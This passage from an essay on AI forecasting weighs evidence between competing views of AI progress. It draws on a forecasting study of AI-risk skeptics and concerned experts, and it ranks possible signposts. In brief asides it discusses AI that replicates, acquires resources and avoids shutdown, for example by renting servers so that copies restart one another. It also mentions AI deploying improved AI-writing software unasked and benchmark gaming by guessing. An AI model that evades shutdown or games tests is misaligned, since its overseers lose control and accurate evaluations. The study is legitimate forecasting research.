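The claim may still hold on a strict reading, because people chose the problems and mathematics needs no laboratory. The Riemann proof is a weaker counterexample, because Levent Alpöge guided the search. The essay doesn't define "independently", so either reading is defensible.

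If the loose reading is right, an event both sides thought unlikely can still favour one of them, because only the ratio of the probabilities they gave it matters. If the *AI 2027* side had given it 10% and Narayanan and Kapoor 2%, its occurrence would multiply the odds by five in favour of the *AI 2027* view. These numbers are invented, but the direction is probably right, since the *AI 2027* side had only barely agreed to the forecasts for early 2029.

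The size of the ratio is harder to judge. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the distinction behind Narayanan and Kapoor's view, between what AI can learn on a computer alone and what it can learn only through real-world trials. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player after about three hours of training. Waymo's self-driving cars took about two decades because each improvement depended on trials on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable new knowledge to require slow real-world testing, such as drug trials. Mathematics, like chess, doesn't require such testing, so a breakthrough there would be weaker evidence against their view than an equally large one in medicine.

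A result that surprises both sides can also favour a third view that neither holds, such as the view that AI will become superhuman wherever a computer can check the work and stay mediocre elsewhere. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| View | Before | Chance it gave the event | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 45% | 10% | 43% |
| AI as normal technology | 45% | 2% | 9% |
| Superhuman only where a computer can check | 10% | 50% | 48% |

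The event makes the *AI 2027* view much more probable relative to its rival but slightly less probable overall. Someone who considered only the two famous views would conclude from the same event that *AI 2027* was now very likely.

### Twenty-two people and 37 questions

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, searched for disagreements more systematically. The researchers recruited 11 people skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

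They were looking for *cruxes*, in this case questions with answers due by 2030 that would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. From about 250 ideas, the researchers chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour. (One of the four, on economic growth, ran to 2070.)

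The debate changed few minds. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason they still disagree.

The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The typical pair, one skeptic and one concerned participant, started 22.7 percentage points apart and expected the answer to narrow the gap to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of roughly 5%. A "yes" would have widened the gap to 30 points, because the concerned participant would have become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all. The expected convergence came entirely from "no", which would have left them 19 points apart.

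The figure is so small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Another reason is that 2100 is a long way from 2030. So the study doesn't show that evidence is useless, and some of its questions look much more informative when the groups' median forecasts are turned into likelihood ratios.

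| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 0.76 |
| The computing needed for a top benchmark score falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 0.87 |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.92 |
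| A robot builds a detailed model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium problem | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 1.1 |

A ratio above one favours the concerned group. The figures are rough because they come from 11 people on each side and most of the forecasts took about ten minutes. But they show that the questions that would count most tend to be about events skeptics hardly expect, so the most likely outcome is a "no" that changes people's views only a little.

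Writing bug-free code, which appears on both of Gary Marcus's lists, would have given these two groups almost no evidence about who was right. Williams asks whether solving the Riemann hypothesis is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In 2023 the concerned group thought such a result less likely than the skeptics did (10% against 20%), and their median estimate of the risk would have been 20% after a "yes", slightly lower than after a "no". If taken literally, these forecasts make the solutions of 2026 count two to one for the skeptics, but the groups are too small for the gap to support that conclusion. The forecasts also don't support treating such a result as a warning of dangerous AI.

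US economic growth averaging 4% a year would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group. Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The skeptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted five named AI safety researchers. Learning whether those researchers had halved their estimates would, on average, have driven the groups further apart. Most likely, they would not have halved them, which would have raised the concerned group's median to 32% and left the skeptics' median unchanged.

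The study concerns a slightly different dispute from the one over language models. Its skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two groups disagreed more about whether such AI would be deadly, and how soon, than about whether anyone would build it.

### How good signposts go wrong

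Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent given each view. If independent, ten benchmarks that each favour $A$ by 1.5 to 1 would multiply the odds by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. If a single improvement in training raised all ten scores, the right factor would be much closer to 1.5. Lists of tasks have the same problem, since one better model may complete five of them in a week. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would respond to several cruxes at once, and they suspect that many of the answers would be correlated.

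A signpost can also lose its value once developers train for it. Kapoor and colleagues note that some leading platforms for testing agents are also used to train them, and that a model can raise its score on multiple-choice medical questions by always guessing, a habit that would harm patients. If developers can train a narrow skill directly, skeptics should expect success too. Their estimate of the chance of success may then rise from 10% to 50%, while the other view's stays at 60%, so the ratio between the two falls from 6 to 1.2. Open-world evaluations are partly meant to avoid this, since it is harder to train for a messy task that nobody has yet specified.

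Some signposts would distinguish the two views well but arrive too late to be useful. One of the study's questions asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second killing 100,000 or doing $10 billion. The concerned group's median forecast was 5%, 20 times the skeptics' 0.25%, but a yes would come only after both disasters had happened. The deployment of strong AGI would settle more of the disagreement, but even later. A company might also automate its research in secret, in which case outsiders would learn of the most important signpost only when the company chose to tell them. Partly for this reason, both groups who wrote the joint essay want companies to share their capability trends with the public.

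Finally, either side can reinterpret a result after seeing it. An AI could "avoid being switched off" by renting servers from several companies so that copies of it restart one another, or by breaking into a guarded data center, which is far harder. A skeptic in the study anticipated a result of "Yes, but only barely" and explained why it wouldn't worry him much. A concerned participant might have the data center in mind when forecasting, then count the rented servers as confirmation.

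People also predict their own reactions badly. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates of the risk. Yet three of the six who lowered their estimates during the project gave the political response to AI as the reason. It helps to write down in advance both sides' probabilities, what a barely positive result would look like, and how much such a result should count.

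### Ranking the signposts

The order below is a judgment about how much each possible answer would favour one view and whether the answer is likely to come early enough to use.

| Rank | Signpost | How well it separates the views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skill at checkable tasks carries over to messy work that nobody trained for | Very well, whichever way it turns out |
| 2 | An agent learns an unfamiliar job over months | Well, though success may come late |
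| 3 | Progress accelerates sharply once AI does nearly all AI research | Very well, but late |
| 4 | AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in realistic tests | Very well if it can, weakly if it can't |
| 5 | AI holds a whole remote job or runs a business without help | Well if it succeeds, less well if it fails |
| 6 | AI poses fruitful questions and invents useful concepts | Fairly well, but experts may need years to judge |
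| 7 | Organisations adopt AI quickly once it can do the work | Well for slow deployment, poorly for the paradigm |
| 8 | Time horizons keep growing | Weakly, unless growth stops for a long time |
| 9 | AI passes the Turing test, or a robot makes coffee | Weakly |
| 10 | AI saturates benchmarks, solves problems people set, or blunders at everyday tasks | Hardly at all |

Carry-over ranks first because the two sides predict opposite results, which can be checked before strong AGI arrives. Paradigm skeptics such as Thane Ruthenis expect very little carry-over. Second Thoughts argues instead that an AI with superhuman programming skill may have learned to plan and manage its own work in ways that help elsewhere. If agents, without special training, improve at planning weddings almost as fast as at proving theorems, that would be strong evidence against skepticism. If they improve rapidly at theorems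 for another three years but barely at weddings, the skeptics will have been right about something important. Progress on the two kinds of work is hard to measure on a common scale.

Learning on the job is nearly as good a signpost, because many skeptics name it as the missing ability and comparing an agent's work in week one with its work in week ten could detect it. It ranks lower because AI might automate research first and then discover how to learn on the job, as Dwarkesh Patel now expects. Given that order, an agent's failure to learn this year would be only modest evidence against his view.

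In the joint essay, both sides expect partial automation of AI research to speed up progress, but not dramatically, because the remaining human work would become the bottleneck. A company's report that AI does half its research would therefore not favor either view. Their predictions differ once AI does nearly all of the research, when only *AI 2027* expects a dramatic acceleration.

Adoption ranks seventh partly because the two sides disagree about how fast it is happening now. Second Thoughts cites a study that found 40% of American adults using generative AI in August 2024, which sounds fast, but the study put its share of working hours at only 0.5% to 3.5%. How closely people supervise AI is also ambiguous evidence, because it reflects what people choose as well as what the AI can do. If a government required a person to approve every important decision, observers would learn little about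 whether the AI could have managed alone.

Time horizons would have ranked higher as a signpost before Cole Wyeth lost his bet that they would stall. Many skeptics now accept that time horizons may keep growing, so another doubling would be weak evidence against their view. A two-year stall would be much more informative, because the forecasters who expect general agents soonest rely on continued growth.
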